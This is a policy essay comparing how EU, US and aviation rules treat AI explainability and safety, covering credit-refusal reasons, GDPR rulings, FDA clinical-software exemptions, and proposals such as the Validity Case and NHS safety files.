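It is doubtful whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. The right applies only where a "high-risk AI system" is involved, and as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring. But the bank could also rely on the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps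 its present model unchanged could therefore be free of the duty to explain well beyond December 2027. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The applicant has formally had the right since August 2026, but until at least the end of 2027 she would do better to rely on other laws.

Article 86 gives way to those laws anyway, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have little practical effect because the older right in data protection law overshadows it.

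### The right of access in data protection law

That older right is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she can demand human review, give her own view, and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

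In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited how much the word "solely" excludes. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Before the ruling, the word seemed to exclude a credit agency that calculated a score and left the decision to a bank.

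Lawyers disagreed for years about how much "meaningful information" a person can demand. The Court answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as too weak. She asked the agency how it had reached this result, and the dispute went through the Austrian authorities and courts.

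The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

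This last suggestion is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The judgment also includes two of the conditions under which an explanation can justify confidence. The Court asks for a faithful explanation when it requires the procedure "actually applied", and for one the person can understand when it rejects formulas. It doesn't require that the explanation would have been different if the assessment had been wrong about her, because it aims to let her check her data and contest the decision.

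Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company claiming this must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever one would reveal a trade secret.

The GDPR's duty on accuracy mainly concerns personal data. If a bank has recorded an applicant's income incorrectly, for example, the applicant can have it corrected. Under the preamble, companies should use appropriate statistical procedures when they profile people, but no article requires a model's predictions to reach a particular level of accuracy. The GDPR also has nothing like the risk management that the AI Act requires.

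The revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers in the EU more specific rights from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated means to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, express her own view and request a review.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before they used machine learning. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to discourage discrimination, teach applicants where they fall short and give them a chance to correct mistakes. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Stating only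 that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must choose its reasons from the factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. It must name a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. To find the most important factors, the lender can look for those on which she scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. It can also use any other method that gives similar results.

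The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose that applicants who only just pass the bank's scorecard earn 30,000 on average, owe 4,000 and have been in their jobs for three years:

| Factor | The refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +31 | +36 | 5 | +30 | none |
| Debt | −10 | −8 | 2 | −8 | 2 |
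| Years in job | +6 | +9 | 3 | +9 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 37 | 10 | 31 | |

Her income is the main reason for the refusal under the first method but isn't a reason at all under the second, which ranks her short time in the job first. For a scorecard, the first method is the same calculation as SHAP attribution with the average applicant as the baseline. The law therefore lets the lender choose the baseline, so two honest lenders with the same scorecard could give her different advice.

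The explanation she gets also has little detail. A lender may write "length of employment" without saying that hers was too short, and it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

A lender that uses an opaque model may not know the true reasons for its decisions. In a 2022 circular, the Bureau said that a lender must not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. Later that year, the Bureau proposed narrowing the regulation's rules on discrimination, which would not change the duty to give reasons.

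Other rules cover accuracy. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, credit agencies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and consumers can dispute errors. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must say so and name the agency. Regulation B requires statistical validation only for scoring systems that use the applicant's age as a predictor. Under guidance issued in 2011, banking supervisors have also expected banks to validate their models in general. This validation is meant to protect the bank from losses, and refused applicants don't get to see the results.

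### Why people might be owed reasons

Both the EU Court's ruling and American credit law treat an explanation as something people can demand for their own sake. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for such a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She says that because institutions such as employers, banks and public agencies have power over people's lives, people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to pursue those interests within the rules.

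To advocate for themselves, people need to know enough about the rules before a decision to plan for it. Someone who wants a mortgage in three years can pay off his debts first if he knows that the lender counts debt double. After a decision, people need to know how the institution applied its rules to them, so that they can point out an error, object to an unfair rule or hold someone responsible. If people have a right to the conditions of self-advocacy, institutions owe them both kinds of explanation.

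None of this depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year and 99% of the refusals are correct. The bank can estimate from its tests that it wrongly refused about 100 people, but it can't tell which ones. It may have refused one of them because it confused her debts with her sister's. If she learns that the bank refused her because of her debts, she can correct the mistake, but a certificate stating that the model is 99% accurate wouldn't help her. Applicants whom the bank rightly refused could also use the explanation to improve their chances next year.

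One objection to a right to an explanation is that applicants may prefer accuracy. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refused 100 people a year and an explainable one wrongly refused 300. A right that ruled out the opaque model would lead to 200 more wrongful refusals a year, and most of those people might never succeed in a complaint. The objection is serious where the difference in accuracy is large, and London makes a similar one for medicine. It is weaker for credit, where the data are tabular and readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones. The right can also be worth having even if, as a more practical objection holds, most people will not read explanations or act on them. A consumer organisation that helps one applicant expose a bad rule also helps everyone else to whom the bank applies it.

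The argument also limits the right to faithful explanations, which a person can understand and act on, of decisions that an institution makes about people. It does not entitle a passenger to an explanation of each braking decision.

### Clinical software that doctors can check

One American rule connects explanation and safety more directly. Makers of medical devices must normally satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is safe and effective, or for many products that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To fall outside the definition of a device, a piece of software must meet four conditions:

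- It doesn't process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns in such signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she need not "rely primarily" on it.

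The last condition is about explanation. Suppose one program suggests a drug and shows the guideline and the facts from the patient's record that it used, so a doctor can check them. Another program suggests the same drug for the same patient using an opaque network. If both meet the other conditions, only the second is a device, and the FDA doesn't review the first before doctors use it.

In guidance finalized in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets the conditions. It recommends that software describe its intended users and patients, the information it needs, the logic of its algorithm in plain language, and the data and studies used to validate it. So the "basis" of a recommendation includes some evidence of how well the software works, and a list of reasons for one output wouldn't be enough. Software for urgent decisions has difficulty meeting the condition,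 because a doctor may not have time to review the basis. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules just because software recommends a single option, when only one is clinically appropriate.

An explanation cannot exempt software that analyses images, so a program that reads chest X-rays remains a medical device even if it comes with excellent heat maps. For other software, the exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can check a recommendation will catch its errors, so her review replaces the regulator's. That assumption is plausible when the software applies a published guideline, but the experiments with clinicians suggest it is much less certain when she has to judge a statistical prediction.

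### Frameworks that keep the properties apart

The NIST framework, which lists safety and explainability separately, is voluntary. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that doesn't do its job can hardly be trustworthy in other ways. Under the framework, organisations should regularly evaluate the system for safety risks and show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that the system can fail safely. In a separate step, they should explain, validate and document the model and interpret its output in context. Completing the second step doesn't replace the first. But the framework sets no minimum for any characteristic and lets organisations decide on the trade-offs between them.

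European aviation guidance is more demanding. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set objectives for machine learning that assists crews and air traffic controllers or works in a team with them. Applicants must assess the system's safety and provide "learning assurance", which is evidence that the training data are suitable and that the model performs as required on new data. The paper divides explainability by audience. Engineers and investigators need explanations during development and after an incident. While they work, pilots and controllers need information about how the system reached a result, given at a suitable time and in suitable detail.

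EASA also anticipates that it may be impossible to explain a system's inner workings well enough. In that case, applicants must reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for instance by monitoring the system's output and switching to a conventional backup. Even with a good explanation, applicants must still complete the safety assessment. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications based on this work.

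The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's articles on transparency and accuracy into account when it adopts aviation rules for AI safety components. Those articles do not bind aircraft manufacturers directly, because the Act leaves aviation to its own regulator.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Explanation duty | Accuracy or safety duty | How the two are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
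| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Providers must enable deployers to interpret outputs and oversee the system | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; acceptable remaining risk | Separate duties that apply together; understanding is meant to help people catch errors |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the affected person | None in the article itself | The right doesn't depend on the system's accuracy and excludes most safety systems |
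| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Companies must explain the procedure they actually applied to a person's data | Personal data must be accurate | The explanation helps the person correct data and contest the decision |
| US credit law | Lenders must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal | Credit reports must be as accurate as reasonable procedures allow; some scoring systems need validation | Mostly separate; reasons can reveal errors in the data |
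| US rule on clinical software | Professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | Software that is a device must meet the FDA's requirements on safety and effectiveness | A reviewable basis helps exempt the software from the safety duty |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Organisations should explain the model and interpret its outputs | Organisations should evaluate safety, validity and reliability | Separate characteristics, with trade-offs left to the organisation |
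| EASA guidance | Engineers, investigators, pilots and controllers should get explanations suited to their work | Safety assessment and learning assurance | Where explanation falls short, applicants must add safety measures |

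## The argument for separate legal requirements

Most of these instruments already treat explanation and safety as separate duties. Several lawyers, doctors and philosophers argue that the law should always do so, and some would stop making explanations a condition for approving medical AI. Their reasons mostly fit into one argument:

1. Accuracy, robustness, safety and explainability are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others.
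2. Evidence that a system has one of them is usually weak evidence that it has another.
3. If developers can satisfy a regulator with explanations, they will put less effort into testing.
4. A duty to explain can keep an opaque system off the market even if it is safer than the explainable alternative.
5. So the law should require each property where it matters, and check each with its own evidence.

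Explainability and safety don't always occur together. The braking rule is easy to understand but dangerous at high speed, while engineers have proved that aircraft neural networks met safety requirements even though nobody can explain the networks' decisions. The argument's other premises need more support.

### Explanations as a condition for medical devices

In 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues made the medical version of the argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They oppose a rule that would require an explanation for every black box, which in practice means a post hoc explanation, but they don't object to interpretable models. A post hoc explanation doesn't necessarily give the actual reasons for an output, so doctors may get only what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. The explanations can also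 be unstable, so that changing a few pixels produces a different and perhaps competing explanation.

Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to rely more on clinical trials for riskier devices. When they wrote, most AI devices had reached the American market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but can reasonably trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts examined it.

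Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. They would require an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, for a system that predicts kidney damage to decide which patients may use a limited number of dialysis machines. They accept the lower accuracy for the sake of procedural fairness.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend thorough validation in many different populations and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use. Babic and Cohen extend the criticism beyond medicine in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They argue that explainability should meet certain conditions before it becomes a legal requirement, and that present methods often fail to meet them and perhaps always will.

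An explanation can itself create a risk. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Suppose an explanation correctly shows that a patient's low body temperature raised their risk score. A doctor might conclude that warming the patient will lower the risk, although the temperature may only be a sign of the disease. If a regulator requires such explanations, it should also require evidence that they don't lead to worse treatment.

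### Decisions that call for reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general duty to explain AI because we expect people to explain only those decisions that call for an explanation, such as refusing a loan. The duty should therefore depend on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it, so a machine translation wouldn't need an explanation as long as it is good.

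The "catch" concerns decisions that do call for reasons. To judge whether an explanation of a refused loan is acceptable, someone needs a list of acceptable considerations, which would include debts and exclude race. Robbins argues that anyone who has such a list could write the rule directly and would not need machine learning. OsloMet, a Norwegian university, summarizes the argument in *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* and gives the example of a rule that refuses a loan if the applicant's debt is more than twice their income.

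The first part of the argument is convincing and fits existing law, which gives refused borrowers a right to reasons but gives passengers no such right. The catch is less convincing, because a bank can know that income, debts and time in a job are acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight to give each, which machine learning can estimate from past loans. People can also recognise a bad consideration that they wouldn't have thought to exclude beforehand, as the doctors did when they saw the rule about asthma. Robbins's argument does show that reasons are most useful when somebody has a standard for judging them, which is also one of the conditions for an explanation to justify confidence.

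### Validity and explainability in one table

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, would make validation a central part of AI regulation. By validation they mean ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | *Valid-explainable:* often a simple model, such as a linear one for managing stock | *Valid-opaque:* often a deep network that performs well; needs accountability and liability rules |
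| **Not valid** | *Pre-valid explainable:* readable but provisional; suitable for supervised trials, not for high stakes | *Non-valid opaque:* needs strict checks before release, and sometimes a ban |

The table shows that a regulator who checks only for explainability would treat the two systems in the left column alike. But the label "pre-valid" is misleading, because it suggests that a readable system which isn't valid just hasn't passed its tests yet. The braking rule would fail at motorway speed however long engineers tested it. Validity also depends on how a system is used. The pneumonia model that learned the asthma pattern belongs in the top row for an insurer forecasting deaths, but in the bottom row for a hospital deciding whom to send home.

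Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel write that validation "inherently ensures safety", which confuses accuracy with safety. The more accurate of two systems can be the more dangerous one, as with the two brain-scan models, and a validation rule based only on how often outputs are correct would favour it. Their policy proposals go beyond validation, however, and include monitoring after release, independent auditors, and liability for failures.

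They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. Developers should have to invest in explainability where its cost is reasonable and it significantly benefits fairness, accountability or human oversight. This condition is easy to meet for a bank with tabular data and a readable model that predicts about as well as an opaque one.

### Who confuses explainability with safety

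Few laws treat an explanation as proof of safety. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel complain that the British government's white paper on AI regulation mentions explainability but doesn't address validity. Yet the white paper's first principle is safety, security and robustness, and transparency and explainability form a separate principle. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes explainability as a central deliverable under European and American policy. That seems doubtful for the AI Act, which requires providers to state a system's accuracy in every case but to give information that helps explain its output only where applicable.

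The confusion is easier to find in lists of goals for explainable AI. Jessica Newman compares three of them in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. A 2018 survey published by the engineering association IEEE includes making sure that an outcome wasn't reached erroneously. The American military research agency DARPA wants users to know under what conditions a system will succeed. The goal in a briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, is to give users confidence that a system is an effective tool. Newman concludes that in all three, explainability is supposed to provide assurance that a system works. DARPA's goal is reasonable if the explanations include test results. The Royal Society's is riskier, because an explanation can give people confidence in an ineffective tool.

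Researchers sometimes make the same connection. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that people often propose explainable AI as a remedy for concerns about robustness and performance on new patients. A heat map may help an engineer find out why a network fails at another hospital, but someone still has to change the network to fix the failure.

Loose wording can cause trouble when organisations buy AI systems. The Alan Turing Institute's workbook counts information about safety and performance as a type of explanation. If a hospital asked suppliers whether their products were explainable, two could truthfully answer yes, one sending test records and the other heat maps. The hospital would learn more by asking how many cases each product missed, under what test conditions, and what reasons, if any, doctors will see.

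The closest the law comes to substituting explainability for safety is the American exemption for clinical software, under which a doctor's review can replace the FDA's. Congress did not confuse explainability with safety, but patients bear the risk if doctors miss errors that the FDA might have found.

Statutes mostly separate explainability from safety already, so the argument is more useful to the people who apply them than to those who write them. Under the same legal text, an inspector can accept or reject a table of attributions as evidence of accuracy.

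### How far the premises hold

The cases already described show that evidence for one property is usually weak evidence for another, but weak evidence can still be useful. By reading the pneumonia model, doctors learned that it would be dangerous in use, which its accuracy score had not revealed. A regulator that requires safety and explainability separately should therefore still accept explanations as evidence in the safety file, especially when they reveal a fault. It should refuse only to treat a good explanation as proof that no fault exists.

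Whether explanations draw effort away from testing depends on whether the law requires both or accepts either. Suppose a company can prepare explanations in 20 working days, while a clinical trial would take 200. The company has an obvious reason to choose the explanations if the regulator accepts either, but it must still complete the trial if the regulator requires both. The AI Act's duties for providers apply together, so the incentive to replace testing with explanations is much weaker there than under the American exemption for clinical software.

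Even when both duties apply, inspectors with little time might check whichever document is easier to read. *False Sense of Security* warns more generally that governance could become a "box-ticking" exercise, with legal thresholds replacing scientific standards, unless governments make clear rules on explainability that account for its technical limits. Finding out whether a duty to explain reduces testing would require comparing developers under different rules. Engineers use explanations mostly to check their own models, so the duty could instead lead some companies to find faults they would otherwise have missed.

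A duty to explain can exclude a safer system only if the duty is strict, because a developer can meet a lax one by attaching a table of SHAP values to nearly any model. Babic and colleagues have in mind a rule that admits only algorithms whose predictions can be explained with reasonable fidelity. That rule would have little effect on performance where simple models do as well as complex ones, for instance when predicting from a few items in a patient's records, but it could rule out the best models for images or genetic data.

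Critics of explanation duties need to specify whether they mean a lax duty or a strict one, because the same rule is unlikely to both displace testing and keep good systems off the market. A lax duty is easy to meet and could displace testing, but it would not keep good systems out. A strict duty could, but nobody can satisfy it with simple paperwork.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, question whether the excluded system would be safer at all. Patients benefit from an accurate system only if doctors use it, and doctors may avoid one they don't understand. Suppose doctors alone detect 85% of cancers, an interpretable system detects 92% and an opaque one 95%. If doctors follow the interpretable system in 90% of cases and the opaque one in 60%, and otherwise rely on their own judgement, the detection rates are

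interpretable: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% = 91.3%

opaque: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91.0%

The interpretable system does slightly better despite its lower accuracy. The opaque one would do better if doctors followed it in more than 63% of cases.

Hatherley and colleagues add that accuracy isn't always what doctors want most. In a study they cite, some pathologists expected an AI system only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then examine themselves. For this purpose they could accept some errors, but they would want to know why the system had picked a region.

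This is a good objection to comparing systems by accuracy alone, but a weaker reason for a legal duty to explain, because a trial with the intended users would already include the effect. If doctors ignored the opaque system, patients in that group would do worse, and the regulator would see it in the results. Manufacturers would then have a reason to build interpretable systems wherever they work better, and could offer an opaque system when it works better.

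### The Validity Case

Requiring separate evidence for each property still leaves open what should happen when the evidence is missing. To address this, Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim on which an institution bases a decision. The institution must substantiate the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence allows, and give people an effective way to challenge and correct the result.

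Mukundan and colleagues suggest as a legal basis the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, which recognised privacy as a fundamental right and connected it with dignity and autonomy. A right to correct records would not help an applicant who agrees that her employment record is accurate but rejects the conclusion that she lacks integrity. They argue that the protection should therefore extend to what institutions infer from the record, and that the institution should bear the burden of proof.

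An assessor who examines a Validity Case can reach one of four findings:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | The institution must reformulate or withdraw it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | The institution must gather evidence, narrow the use or not rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Only that use is allowed, with monitoring and any other legal conditions |
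| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | The institution must suspend the affected use, investigate, and reconsider past decisions |

Mukundan and colleagues apply this to the employer that predicts how long applicants will stay. If the employer wants to reject everyone with a low score automatically, it is claiming that these applicants are likely to leave within a year, that they lack diligence, and that rejecting them will improve recruitment. The assessor should make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, including from the reasons it gives applicants and its guidance to managers. The employer has to wait to automate rejections until it has evidence about the whole range of applicants and the effects of the policy. It could, for example, follow a new group of applicants or compare the score with a validated test of the work itself.

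A duty to explain would not produce this result. The employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that her short last job and long commute had lowered her score, and go on rejecting people like her. Newman describes a real case in England, where students learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Understanding the rule didn't make them trust it, and they protested until the government abandoned the grades. The disclosure was useful because people could act on it, but they needed public pressure to get a remedy that a Validity Case would have built in.

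The proposal also corrects a weakness in the call for trials. A trial might show that doctors spend less time on paperwork when a language model summarises patients' records, but not that the summaries keep the clinical meaning, for instance that "possible drug reaction" hasn't become "drug allergy". In a study of 100 emergency visits that Mukundan and colleagues cite, 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, though the potential harm was low on average. Likewise, a successful trial of an AI system used with specialists is evidence that the combination works, but little evidence of how the system would perform alone.

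Some of these requirements already exist in law. The AI Act requires providers to examine their assumptions about what their data measure. It also bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and its preamble cites the scientific limitations of such systems. The ban applies even if a provider can explain how its system works.

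Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed template provides no assurance by itself, and that nobody has yet tested whether assessors would reach consistent findings. A Validity Case is also not a safety case, because an institution could show that its claim about a patient is valid and still harm her through a poor decision, a software failure or a cyberattack.

### Objections to separating the duties

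**Human oversight is a safety measure, and people can't oversee what they can't interpret.** Article 14 of the AI Act rests on this reasoning, which is sound but incomplete. A doctor who doesn't know what a score means can't tell when to override it. But she may need only a clear statement of what the score means, how often it is wrong and for which patients, not an explanation of each output. If a manufacturer relies on explanations to help her catch errors, it is presenting them as a safety measure and should test them as one. In the experiment with biased models, heat maps did not clearly help clinicians, so a regulator should ask how many planted errors doctors catch with and without the explanations.

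Babic and colleagues respond to the argument that investigators need explanations to find the cause of an accident. They say a post hoc explanation can hide the cause, since it only approximates what the system did. Many systems also have several opaque parts, and an investigator would have to combine partial explanations of them.

A duty to keep records would often be more useful. Suppose dose-AI recommends twice the proper dose for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. If the hospital has kept the input and the exact version of the model, an investigator can run the case again. She might find that someone entered the weight as 154, the figure in pounds, and that the model recommends the proper dose once she corrects it. If the inputs are right, she has to find out why the model still recommended the wrong dose. An interpretable model makes that much easier, and accounts of internal computation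 may help with an opaque one. So the objection supports duties to keep records and to give investigators access to the model, and in some fields a preference for interpretable models, but not accepting explanations instead of tests before release.

**Testing can't cover a system that accepts any input.** Mukundan and colleagues agree that benchmark scores are no guarantee for open-ended conversations with a language model, but an explanation of one answer covers even less. Tests can also reveal that a use is unsafe, even if they can't prove that one is safe. In a study by Draelos and colleagues (2026), doctors examined four public chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions from patients and judged between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. These figures don't measure how often patients get unsafe advice in ordinary use, but a regulator could reasonably refuse to let these chatbots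 advise patients unsupervised.

Regulators can also allow narrower uses that can be tested. A hospital might use a language model only to draft replies that a doctor reads before sending. It could then collect a sample of real messages, count the errors in the drafts, and measure how many the doctors miss.

Separate duties cost more because each additional check takes time, and small companies may find several of them hard to afford. In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch argues against sweeping ethical mandates and prefers narrow procedural safeguards, such as good documentation and clear accountability, within established areas of law. Separate duties are compatible with this approach because they require separate evidence, not necessarily separate authorities or forms. A provider can test its model once and share the results with every hospital that buys it, as Mukundan and colleagues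 suggest, while each hospital checks only what differs locally.

Separate requirements can also reduce costs. If Robbins is right that the duty to explain depends on the decision, the developer of a translation program doesn't need to explain the program's choice of words. A developer of emergency brakes could test them in rain with the money it would otherwise spend on explanations. The costs of meeting both requirements fall mainly on developers of systems that make important decisions about people and can also injure them, and both requirements serve a purpose for those systems.

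### Building explanations into NHS safety files

A more radical alternative is to make explanations part of the safety evidence. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes this for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the NHS has not adopted the proposal. Two existing NHS standards require manufacturers and hospitals to keep a log of hazards and write a safety case for health software. The standards were written for predictable, rule-based software and don't specify what evidence to provide about an AI model's reasoning.

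Gigiu would add explanations at five stages without creating any new documents. The third column below lists other evidence that a hospital would still need at each stage:

| Stage | Evidence from explanations | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Average SHAP scores show which features dominate | Error rates for different groups of patients |
| Validation | Explanations of single predictions agree with clinical reasoning | Accuracy on patients from other hospitals |
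| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians can understand and use the explanations | A comparison of decisions with and without them |
| Release | A summary links the explanations to the safety case | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Monitoring | Attributions stay stable over time | Counts of missed cases and false alarms |

This design is the best one for anyone who thinks explainability and safety belong together, because it gives each explanation a specific use. In a simulated example, an AI system predicts sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results. SHAP scores show that the system relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives little weight to lactate and breathing rate. It may therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, so the safety team records this as a hazard. Developers then add data and retrain the model. The new SHAP scores are better balanced, explanations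 of individual predictions fit what doctors know about the body, and the team adds these results to the safety case.

The first half of the example connects explainability and safety correctly, because the SHAP scores suggest a specific danger that somebody can investigate, much as the asthma rule did. The second half comes close to confusing the two. The danger was that the system would miss unusual cases, but the example doesn't include the number missed before and after retraining. If the old model missed 60 of 200 such patients, the team needs to know whether the new one misses 20 or 70, and they can't learn that from a higher attribution for lactate. Balance isn't a goal in itself either, since a good model should give most weight to whatever predicts sepsis best.

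Monitoring SHAP attributions can also miss a rise in false alarms, because SHAP does not use actual outcomes in its calculation. Suppose 30% of the patients whom the system flags develop sepsis. The hospital then introduces a preventive treatment that reduces this to 10% without changing any of the measurements the system uses. The share of false alarms rises from 70% to 90%, but the attributions stay the same. Attributions can reveal other changes, such as a new laboratory machine reporting higher values, before anyone knows which patients fell ill. A hospital therefore has reason to monitor both attributions and outcomes.

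Gigiu describes the role of explanations in two ways. The paper calls explainability a "core safety function", but also says that explanations should corroborate other evidence and must not replace tests of performance, bias and safety. The second description connects explainability and safety without confusing them, and is compatible with separate legal requirements. The hospital would have to give the regulator evidence of safety, and explanations would be one source of it. To put this into practice, the NHS could add a rule that nobody may close a hazard in the log based on explanations alone, so the sepsis team would have to count the missed patients.

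No working hospital has tried the framework. Gigiu suggests starting with lower-risk uses, such as help with clinical documentation. A pilot could give two safety teams the same model with the same planted faults, show explanations to only one team, and compare how many faults each finds before release.
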